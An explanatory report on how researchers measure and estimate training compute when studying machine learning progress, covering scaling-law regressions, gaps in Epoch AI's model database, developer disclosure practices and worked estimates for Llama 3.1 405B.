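# Measuring training compute in studies of machine learning progress when direct data is missing

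## What is training compute, and why do studies of progress need it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data describes one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that training its successor GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

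A new model can outperform an old one because its developer trained it with more compute, or because the developer used better methods and data. Forecasters need to know which matters more, because if most progress comes from more compute, it should slow down once developers can no longer multiply the amount they use. If most of it comes from better methods, then, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, developers could reach a given capability with far less compute than today's methods need, and rivals could copy them soon after. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know how much compute was used to train each model. Developers often don't publish that figure, so researchers calculate it, guess it or use another measure instead.

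### What the number includes

The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines compute as all the arithmetic in the training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final run, which produced the finished model, mainly because researchers seldom publish anything about earlier experiments and failed attempts. Training compute measured this way is therefore much less than the total compute a developer uses for research.

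A model's training compute also depends on which stages are counted, so two researchers can report different figures for the same model even if they agree on every fact about it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts pretraining (the first stage, on large amounts of text) and the training of any existing model that the developer built on, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. The choice of stages made little difference while pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the total, as it did when European legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that the choice now matters much more, because developers also use a lot of compute on later training for reasoning and on generating artificial training data.

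Training compute is easy to confuse with several of its ingredients. One of Epoch AI's worked examples pulls them apart. OpenAI reported that it trained ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes that training achieved 30% of the peak, a share known as utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

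$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 125 \times 10^{12} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. Total compute depends on both the number of chips and how long they run, so 2,500 chips running for one day perform as many FLOP as 25 chips running for 100 days, if utilisation is equal.

Money is a poor substitute for compute as a measure, because a dollar buys more operations as chips improve and sellers compete. In *The Price of Progress*, Thompson and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of around 5 to 10 each year, which they attribute to a combination of economic forces, hardware and algorithms. A researcher who used dollars instead of FLOP would have trouble separating these causes.

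Moreover, those prices are for running finished models. The arithmetic a model does to answer a question is called inference compute. It is separate from training compute and accumulates for as long as people use the model. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, gain much of their performance from inference compute, so a study that records only training compute will make them look more efficient than they are.

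### What scaling laws found

Researchers rely on training compute because performance responds to it so regularly. Work on scaling laws, which took off with a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, relates a model's performance to three quantities: its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the amount of training data, and compute. The measure of performance is usually loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

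$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the parameter count and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A language model's training compute is roughly six times the product of N and D, so the equation also relates compute to loss.

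In the formula, multiplying N by ten shrinks the second term by the same proportion whether the model started out small or large. Because equal multiplications of resources bring equal proportional gains, researchers throughout the literature work with the logarithm of compute. An increase of one in the base-10 logarithm means ten times as much compute, which is called an order of magnitude.

Benchmarks are tests scored from 0 to 100%. Because no model can score above the maximum, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves to the high end of scores on six benchmarks, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks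 into a single capability score and found that it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

The choice between loss and benchmarks also determines which progress a study can measure. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A study of loss therefore does not measure improvements from that stage.

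### From a regression to a rate of progress

A regression is a method for finding the equation that best fits a set of observations, usually the one with the smallest squared gaps between predicted and actual values. Suppose a researcher has collected the test score, training compute C and release date of a few hundred models. The basic equation is:

$$\text{performance} = a + b \cdot \log_{10}(C) + g \cdot \text{year} + \text{error}$$

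The regression estimates a, b and g. The constant a is a starting level. The coefficient b is the number of points a model gains from ten times as much compute at the same release date, and g is the number of points gained per year at the same compute. The error is the part of a particular model's result that the equation doesn't explain.

Researchers include compute here as a control variable so that its effect does not end up in another variable's coefficient. Ideally, they would compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model trained with the same compute. Such pairs are scarce, so the regression uses b to adjust for the difference in compute, and this adjustment can only be as accurate as the compute figures.

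Points per year on some test are not very informative, but dividing by b converts them into compute. If better methods add g points in a year, a developer who didn't wait would have to raise log₁₀(C) by g/b to get the same gain, so a year of better methods is worth g/b orders of magnitude of compute. This literature defines algorithmic progress as the corresponding fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, which is a factor of 10^(g/b) each year.

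If b is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and g is 5 points a year, then g/b is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. A score that took 10²⁴ FLOP in one year takes about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP the next year and 10²³ FLOP the year after. The same gain can be expressed as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after that date has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. The test's scale doesn't affect these results because the points cancel out of g/b. If the scale were 0 to 1,000, b and g would both be ten times larger and the ratio would be the same.

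Published regressions are more elaborate but follow the same logic. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They transformed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to straighten out the S-shape, replaced the year with three release periods, and added controls for the developer. Ten times the compute raised the transformed score by 0.79. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first, at equal compute and allowing for the developer. The ratio is about 0.88, and 10^0.88 gives their headline figure: matching late models with early methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. (The middle period comes out at 0.70, so the whole gain falls in the first step and none in the second. It would be rash to read 7.5 as a steady annual rate.)

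Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added time to the scaling law by letting "effective" parameters and data grow exponentially with the year. They fitted this law to about 230 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

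One could skip the equation and look for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for image classifiers and found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. But *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that choosing an easy or a difficult performance threshold can change the estimated pace of progress by around a factor of ten. That is a good reason to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, though both methods require compute data.

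"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading name for g, because g includes the effect of anything that improves with the release date and is missing from the equation, most obviously better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The split may well be different for large models, since these runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than GPT-3. Either way, a regression on release dates would count both gains as algorithmic progress.

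### Compute and calendar time rise together

Developers have used more compute over time. The equation would be fairly reliable if the amount had instead varied at random over the years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and that of the ten largest by 5.3 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models. These rates equal 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

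To see why this is awkward, add compute growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to the example. Compute then contributes 6 points a year and algorithms 5, and scores rise by 11. Now suppose that every model sat exactly on this trend. The data would contain the figure of 11 points a year and nothing more. Many pairs of coefficients would fit it perfectly:

| Points per tenfold compute (b) | Points per year at fixed compute (g) | Implied algorithmic progress |
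|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1.4 times a year |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 times a year |
| 5 | 8 | 40 times a year |

Only models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones, provide evidence for choosing between these rows. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the compute figures for a minority of models.

Errors in those figures can be mistaken for algorithmic progress if they change with the release date. Suppose true compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year but recorded compute grows by only 0.4, perhaps because the estimates for newer models are too low. Even if the researcher has the correct b of 10, compute now accounts for only 4 of the 11 points, and the remaining 7 are attributed to the year. Algorithmic progress then appears to be 5 times a year instead of 3.2, solely because of the measurement error. If the estimates for newer models are too high, algorithmic progress appears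 slower than it is. Getting every model wrong by the same factor would change only a, not the estimate of progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues ran into the problem of correlated trends in real data. A plain regression on compute and release date put progress at about 20 times a year, but they trust that estimate less because compute and better algorithms arrived together. Their preferred method gave about 6 times a year. It estimates the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe, where algorithms stay fixed while compute varies. This method is cleaner in principle, but it relied on three families of four models each, and the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year depending on the family.

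Even with accurate compute data, the basic equation can mismeasure progress because it assumes that a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Some algorithms help more in larger runs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a finding from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With an innovation like that, measured progress continues as developers scale up, even without further discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggests that growing compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP.

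*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On a logarithmic measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A plot of loss against release date cannot show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the change.

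Outsiders have seen more at Anthropic, where the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and had access to data on its training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. Other researchers cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

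## How much training compute data is missing, and for which models?

The largest public source of training compute figures is Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch AI introduced the first version in 2021, and by late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, the oldest from 1950. Each model has a row, and each fact about it a column. Epoch AI's *Records* gives the number of models that have an entry in each column:

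| Column | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3,718 | nearly 100% |
| Parameter count | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The 38% for training compute includes Epoch AI's own estimates, so developers reported a smaller share themselves. Staff enter the developer's figure if there is one, and otherwise try to estimate compute from the model's size and training data, or from the chips and the training time. A blank therefore usually means that the developer published neither the figure nor enough detail for an estimate. Epoch AI labels its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, so some of the recorded figures are also very uncertain.

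About 30% of the models count as "notable", and Epoch AI uses this subset for its own trend estimates. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance (usually on a recognised benchmark) or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeded $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion. An older version of the rules required only 1,000 citations, so studies that downloaded the data in different years may have different samples even when they cover the same period.

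In December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models and found that about half have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The counts for the notable subset and the full dataset imply that only about a third of the remaining models have a figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, says the missing figures are mostly for frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Developers reported none of the figures on her timeline of leading models, and almost no model on it from the past year has even a rough estimate.

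One exception is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, which has the highest estimate in the database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data notes that the top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. This is weak evidence about who uses the most compute, because the ranking leaves out models without estimates.

Coverage appears to have improved between 2010 and 2023, however. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a known compute figure. Since 2010, the number of notable base models released each year had grown by 12% annually, and the number with a compute figure by 18%. If those rates held throughout, the share with a figure roughly doubled over the period. A researcher who uses only models with compute figures therefore excludes most of the latest leading models, but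 also many models from the early 2010s.

### What developers publish

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model entries from 17 families against 24 criteria about pretraining. An entry is one release, or a group of variants that share documentation. All of them have downloadable weights (the trained parameter values), so the audit does not cover closed models such as GPT-4. ChatGPT made a first pass through each model's technical report and official documents, and both authors then checked every score.

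Only two entries, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for compute in the final training run, while 37 met the criterion for data size. Nineteen gave the type and number of chips, but only two gave the training duration in the required form.

The low number for compute partly reflects a strict criterion that requires developers to explain how they measured or estimated the figure. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model scored zero because the report doesn't explain the method. Other reports gave GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, without enough detail about the method or the training stage. Most of these models are still usable in a study of algorithmic progress. Anyone can count the parameters in downloadable weights, and can then estimate the compute if the developer also gives the data size and the number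 of times training repeated the data. The four entries that failed on data size were Google's Gemma 3 and all three from Mistral.

Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the previous one in its family, which gave 24 comparisons in ten families. Across the four compute criteria, later releases gained credit six times and lost it ten times. Most of these changes concerned the chips or the company that supplied them. Only two concerned the compute total itself, which OLMo 2 gained credit for and OLMo 3 lost. A release could lose credit even if no document had been withdrawn, because Islam and Zaman credited an earlier report only if the later release explicitly stated that it still applied. Sixteen changes in a hand-picked sample are weak evidence of a general decline, but they show that a researcher can't count on a family's next release to be as well documented as its last.

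For closed models, the best survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which is also the source of the audit's criteria. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. The companies averaged 26% on those nine, a figure raised by IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer, which scored 100% and were the only two to disclose compute for the final training run. The other eleven averaged 12%, mainly for naming their compute provider, and four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney) scored zero.

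One company, AI21 Labs, disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its 2024 entry but gave no figure in 2025. The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 40, but the drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter.

The two companies that disclosed everything had fairly modest training runs. IBM reported that the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 8B model cost $2 million, and Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Wan and colleagues observe that developers are least open about the models that probably took the most compute.

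Developers seldom explain why they don't disclose training compute. OpenAI did in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training compute. Wan and colleagues infer that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and mention that Anthropic and Google have cited security for withholding other information. They also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, which makes compute harder to calculate because outsiders often need the data size. Cost is a weak reason for withholding compute, since companies already track it, as Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. They argue that companies should have to publish it.

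### Three kinds of missingness

How much missing compute figures harm a study depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let R be 1 if a model's compute figure is available and 0 if it is missing. Let C be the model's true compute, and let X be everything else the researcher knows about the model, such as its release date, developer, test scores and whether its weights are public.

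Data is **missing completely at random** if the chance of having a figure is the same for every model:

$$P(R=1 \mid C, X) = P(R=1)$$

If a software fault deleted a random tenth of the values in Epoch AI's compute column, a researcher would have fewer models to study, but those models would still be a fair sample.

Data is **missing at random**, a confusing name, if the chance varies with the known facts but not with compute once those facts are fixed:

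$$P(R=1 \mid C, X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

Suppose closed developers publish training compute for 20% of their models and open developers for 80%, regardless of how much compute each model used. Closed models with published figures then resemble closed models without them. A researcher can correct for the imbalance by giving more weight to the closed models with published figures, or by imputation, which estimates each missing figure from similar models.

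Data is **missing not at random** if the chance that a model's compute figure is missing still depends on the compute itself, C, after allowing for the model's observed characteristics, X. For example, a developer might release two closed models in the same month with similar test scores, but publish the figure only for the smaller one because rivals could use the larger figure to work out how much it had invested. The published figures would then be too low on average, and a researcher who had only those figures could not tell by how much.

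The first case is easy to rule out, since disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the weights are open. Choosing between the other two is harder because a direct test would require the missing figures. The best argument for "missing at random" is that secrecy looks like company policy. If OpenAI withholds the figure for small and large models alike, then once we know the developer, a model's size doesn't help predict whether its figure is missing.

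Even so, "missing not at random" is the safer assumption for frontier models. Competition gives developers a reason to hide the amount of compute itself, and the pattern that Wan and colleagues observed is what one would expect if they hid their largest runs. More importantly, corrections for data missing at random require compute figures for some models of the same kind and date. Developers have disclosed almost none for the past year's leading models, so a researcher would have to extrapolate from open models or much older closed ones. The gaps in papers from the early 2010s probably have more to do with the reporting habits of the time, so "missing at random" may be close enough for them.

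The missing figures may not all be enormous. Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. A developer may also withhold a figure to hide that it got strong results from little compute.

### What happens when researchers drop incomplete rows

The simplest way to deal with the gaps is to leave out every model that has one, but this skews the sample towards open models. If 100 models are split evenly between open and closed, the disclosure rates from the example above leave 40 open models and 10 closed ones, so the closed share falls from a half to a fifth. The real database has the same tilt towards open models, and towards academic and non-profit groups that publish their methods in full. Wan and colleagues found that developers with open weights scored higher than closed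 ones, with the largest gap on the resources that go into a model, including data and compute. However, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights and still scored in the bottom half overall. Leaving out models with gaps also makes the leading models in the sample older, because the newest ones often lack figures.

If the same equation holds for every kind of model, and the gaps in the data depend only on compute and release date, a regression on an unrepresentative sample still gives coefficients that are right on average, even when developers hide their largest runs. The coefficients are biased when the gaps are related to how well a model performs for its compute.

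Growing secrecy about compute could easily make algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Suppose closed models score 10 points higher than open ones at equal compute because their developers have better methods. In the first year, closed models make up half of the models with complete data, which raises the average score by 5 points. Two years later, more developers keep compute secret and closed models make up only a fifth, which raises the average by 2 points. The change in the sample has lowered the average by 3 points, or 1.5 points a year. If the true gain at fixed compute is 5 points a year and ten times the compute adds 10 points, algorithmic progress would be measured at 2.2 times a year instead of 3.2.

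Controlling for the developer would remove this error if some developers have models with compute figures in both periods. Otherwise, the regression measures progress among developers that publish their figures, which may not match progress at the most secretive companies.

Epoch AI ran into a mild version of the problem when it broke down the growth of training compute at the frontier since 2018. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53, which together imply that compute grew by a factor of about 3.6. But Epoch AI calculated each rate from the models that had data for that quantity. For the models that had data for all three, the product grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI calculated directly from compute figures. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to each quantity being missing for different models.

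### Models that never enter the database

Models that Epoch AI never recorded don't appear in its database even as blank cells, and they are mostly small, weak or obscure. Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to become public, but smaller ones may not. It adds prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the most recent part of the database over-represents prominent models. Coverage also varies by field and period. By Epoch AI's count in June 2026, the database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

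The notability rules narrow the sample further. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and only 156 of them were notable. The cost threshold for notability can rise with the cost of the most expensive training run, which makes it harder for cheap models to qualify. The other models in the database aren't a random sample either, because staff added some after coming across them in other projects, including research on algorithmic progress (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Models*, 2025).

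Selecting models by notability can distort a regression even if every compute figure is accurate. A model that was expensive to train can qualify on cost alone, however poor its results, while a cheap one needs a benchmark record, a very high citation count or some other distinction. The cheap models in the sample will therefore tend to be unusually good for their compute.

Suppose three models from the same year were trained with 10²² FLOP and scored 30, 40 and 50 points, and three others were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 50, 60 and 70. The averages are 40 and 60, so ten times the compute adds 10 points. If all three higher-compute models count as notable but only the best lower-compute one does, the averages become 50 and 60, and ten times the compute appears to add only 5 points. If the gain at fixed compute is still 5 points a year, measured algorithmic progress rises from a factor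 of 3.2 a year to a factor of 10. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by spreading secrecy, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Small recent models are also the most useful ones for separating the effect of compute from that of release date in a regression, and another of Epoch AI's rules makes them less likely to be included. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI gives preference to the version that used the most compute and includes the others only if they are notable in their own right. Ho, Denain and colleagues relied on those smaller versions for their within-family estimate.

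## How is training compute calculated from published details of a model?

Researchers calculate training compute in two ways. They can count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model of known size on a known amount of data, or they can work out how many operations the chips performed during training. OpenAI used both methods in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains them in more detail.

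Profilers, which are programs that record what other software does as it runs, can only measure operations while a model trains, so they can't be used on a model that somebody else has already trained. Epoch AI also tried several profilers and found that most gave wrong counts for a full training step.

### Counting operations

Most of a language model's parameters are weights that connect one layer to the next. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. At two operations per weight, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the parameter count.

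The backward pass then works out how to change the weights to reduce the error in the prediction. This takes two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which gives the change to make. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs that result for its own calculation. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. Over D training tokens, the total is:

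$$C \approx (2N + 4N) \times D = 6ND$$

The formula leaves out the operations used to update the weights. An update takes a few operations per parameter, but it happens only once per batch, and the batches for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B held up to 16 million tokens. The update is negligible compared with the 6 operations per parameter that the formula counts for each of those tokens.

D is the total number of tokens that the model processes, including repeats. If a developer makes four passes, or "epochs", through a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, D is 4 trillion. A researcher who used the size of the dataset instead would get a quarter of the true compute.

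N can also be misleading, because not every parameter is used in two operations per token. The model looks up each token in a table of word embeddings, which takes no arithmetic. This matters for small models, where the table can hold a large share of the parameters. The original transformer from 2017 had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the difference comes from the embeddings, which made up 29% of the parameters, compared with about 0.5% in Llama 3.1 405B.

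Image models often err in the other direction. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so it uses each weight thousands of times. One of Epoch AI's examples has 16 filters, each with 125 weights, which the layer applies at 40,000 positions. Those 2,000 parameters therefore take 1.6 × 10⁸ operations per image in the forward pass, or 80,000 each. The remedy is to count connections, meaning every separate use of a weight, and to allow two operations for each. (Epoch AI's worked answer for this layer is 1.0 × 10¹², which is 6,400 times too high. The calculation has the size of the image where the size of the filter belongs, although the formula in the article's own table is correct.)

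For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of active parameters, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks, or experts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, the active parameters give 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times as much and more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

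6ND leaves out part of the attention step, in which a transformer compares each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it can draw on at once. 6ND misses these comparisons because they use no parameters, but their number grows with the length of the context. NVIDIA publishes a count for Llama 3.1 405B that includes them. At 8,192 tokens of context, it comes to 2.65 × 10¹² operations per token, 9% more than 6N.

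For a context of 131,072 tokens, the same formula gives 3.2 × 10¹² operations per token for the comparisons alone, more than the rest of the model needs. Meta trained on contexts that long only near the end, increasing the length in six stages over about 800 billion tokens. Even if all those tokens had used the full length, the phase would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12% of Meta's stated budget. The real share was probably well below that, since NVIDIA's formula counts comparisons in both directions and a language model compares each token only with earlier ones.

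### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The number of chips and the training time come from the developer's paper or model card, often multiplied together as GPU-hours. The peak speed comes from the chip maker's datasheet and depends on the number format used in training, which researchers sometimes have to infer from the year and the developer.

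Researchers usually have to guess utilisation because few developers report it. Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because the work seldom divides evenly among them. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large distributed runs and chooses a value based on similar models from the same period.

Known values can fall outside that range. Epoch AI cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. For LLaMA 65B, an earlier Meta model, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) derives 49% from Meta's statement that each chip processed about 380 tokens per second. Assuming 40% would overestimate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 1.6 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.4, which are tolerable errors for most purposes.

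Assuming a utilisation rate is riskier for academic models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed a few training steps of several models on the sort of hardware universities own, and extrapolated to the full run. With default settings, the Pythia language models took about six times as long as they would have at peak speed, which implies a utilisation of about 17%. Tuning the settings made training 4.3 times faster on average. Pythia-1B, for instance, needed 41 days on four A100 chips before tuning and 18 days afterwards. A researcher who assumed the same utilisation for both runs would conclude that the slower one used 2.3 times as much compute, although both would have produced the same model from the same amount of data.

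A published utilisation figure makes the hardware method more accurate but less independent of operation counting. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model requires by the number the chips could have performed at peak. Multiplying utilisation by that peak number therefore recovers the developer's own operation count.

### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

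Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. It is also a "dense" model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta states the same total, 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is so close that Meta probably used this formula too. If so, the match confirms the inputs but is only weak evidence that the method is accurate, so the hardware figures are a better check.

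They come from the model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. (With 16,384 chips running at once, that is about 78 days.) NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the number format that Meta used to report its utilisation. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

$$(30.84 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

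The two methods agree if utilisation was 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 1.1 × 10²⁶, or about 35%.

That is slightly lower than any figure Meta reported. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in the long-context phase. The gap probably arises because Meta measured these values while training was running, whereas the GPU-hours may well include time when it wasn't. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and reported that just over 90% of the time was spent on useful training. If the share was exactly 90%, 35% over all hours corresponds to 38% while the model was training, which is the bottom of Meta's range.

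The other likely cause is attention. NVIDIA's fuller count raises total compute to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the implied utilisation to 38% over all hours, or 42% over productive time. That fits Meta's figures well. The match can't be exact, because the model card defines the hours only as the total GPU time required for training each model, which might include some post-training.

An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above Meta's figure. The same assumption would have been further off for NVIDIA's own benchmark runs of this model, which reached 54–55% utilisation on up to 2,304 of the same chips.

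### Choices that change the answer

Differences of 10 or 20% are unavoidable. Larger ones tend to come from inconsistent definitions, which can double or halve a figure even when the arithmetic is correct. The table applies a few of these definitions to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6ND, but with each multiply-add as one operation | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
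| Hardware method at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, with the H100's "sparse" peak | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, with the GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |

The second row arises because chips can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Chip makers and Epoch AI count this as two operations, but some papers and profilers count it as one. A researcher has to double figures that count it as one before using them.

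NVIDIA's datasheets can mislead because they advertise a sparse peak, which is twice the ordinary, or dense, rate. Recent NVIDIA chips reach this speed by skipping some multiplications when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Epoch AI treats the sparse peak as relevant only to running finished models. The right figure for training is the dense rate, which *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, also gives as 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100.

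The extra GPU-hours in the last row were used to train the 8B and 70B models. Meta's figure of 39.3 million GPU-hours is the cumulative total for all the models, but readers could easily mistake it for the total for the largest model alone.

To save memory, developers sometimes discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. This recomputation can be hard to spot, and it raises the chips' work from about 6 to about 8 operations per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a training-time formula from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software that uses 8ND for this reason. The extra operations don't improve the model, so 6ND is the better measure for studies of algorithmic progress, provided that they use it for every model. Meta avoided recomputation for its 8,192-token sequences,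 so the choice makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI leaves failed runs and experiments out of its totals. An operation count excludes them automatically, along with any work the developer repeated after a crash. GPU-hours may include any of this, depending on how the developer kept its records.

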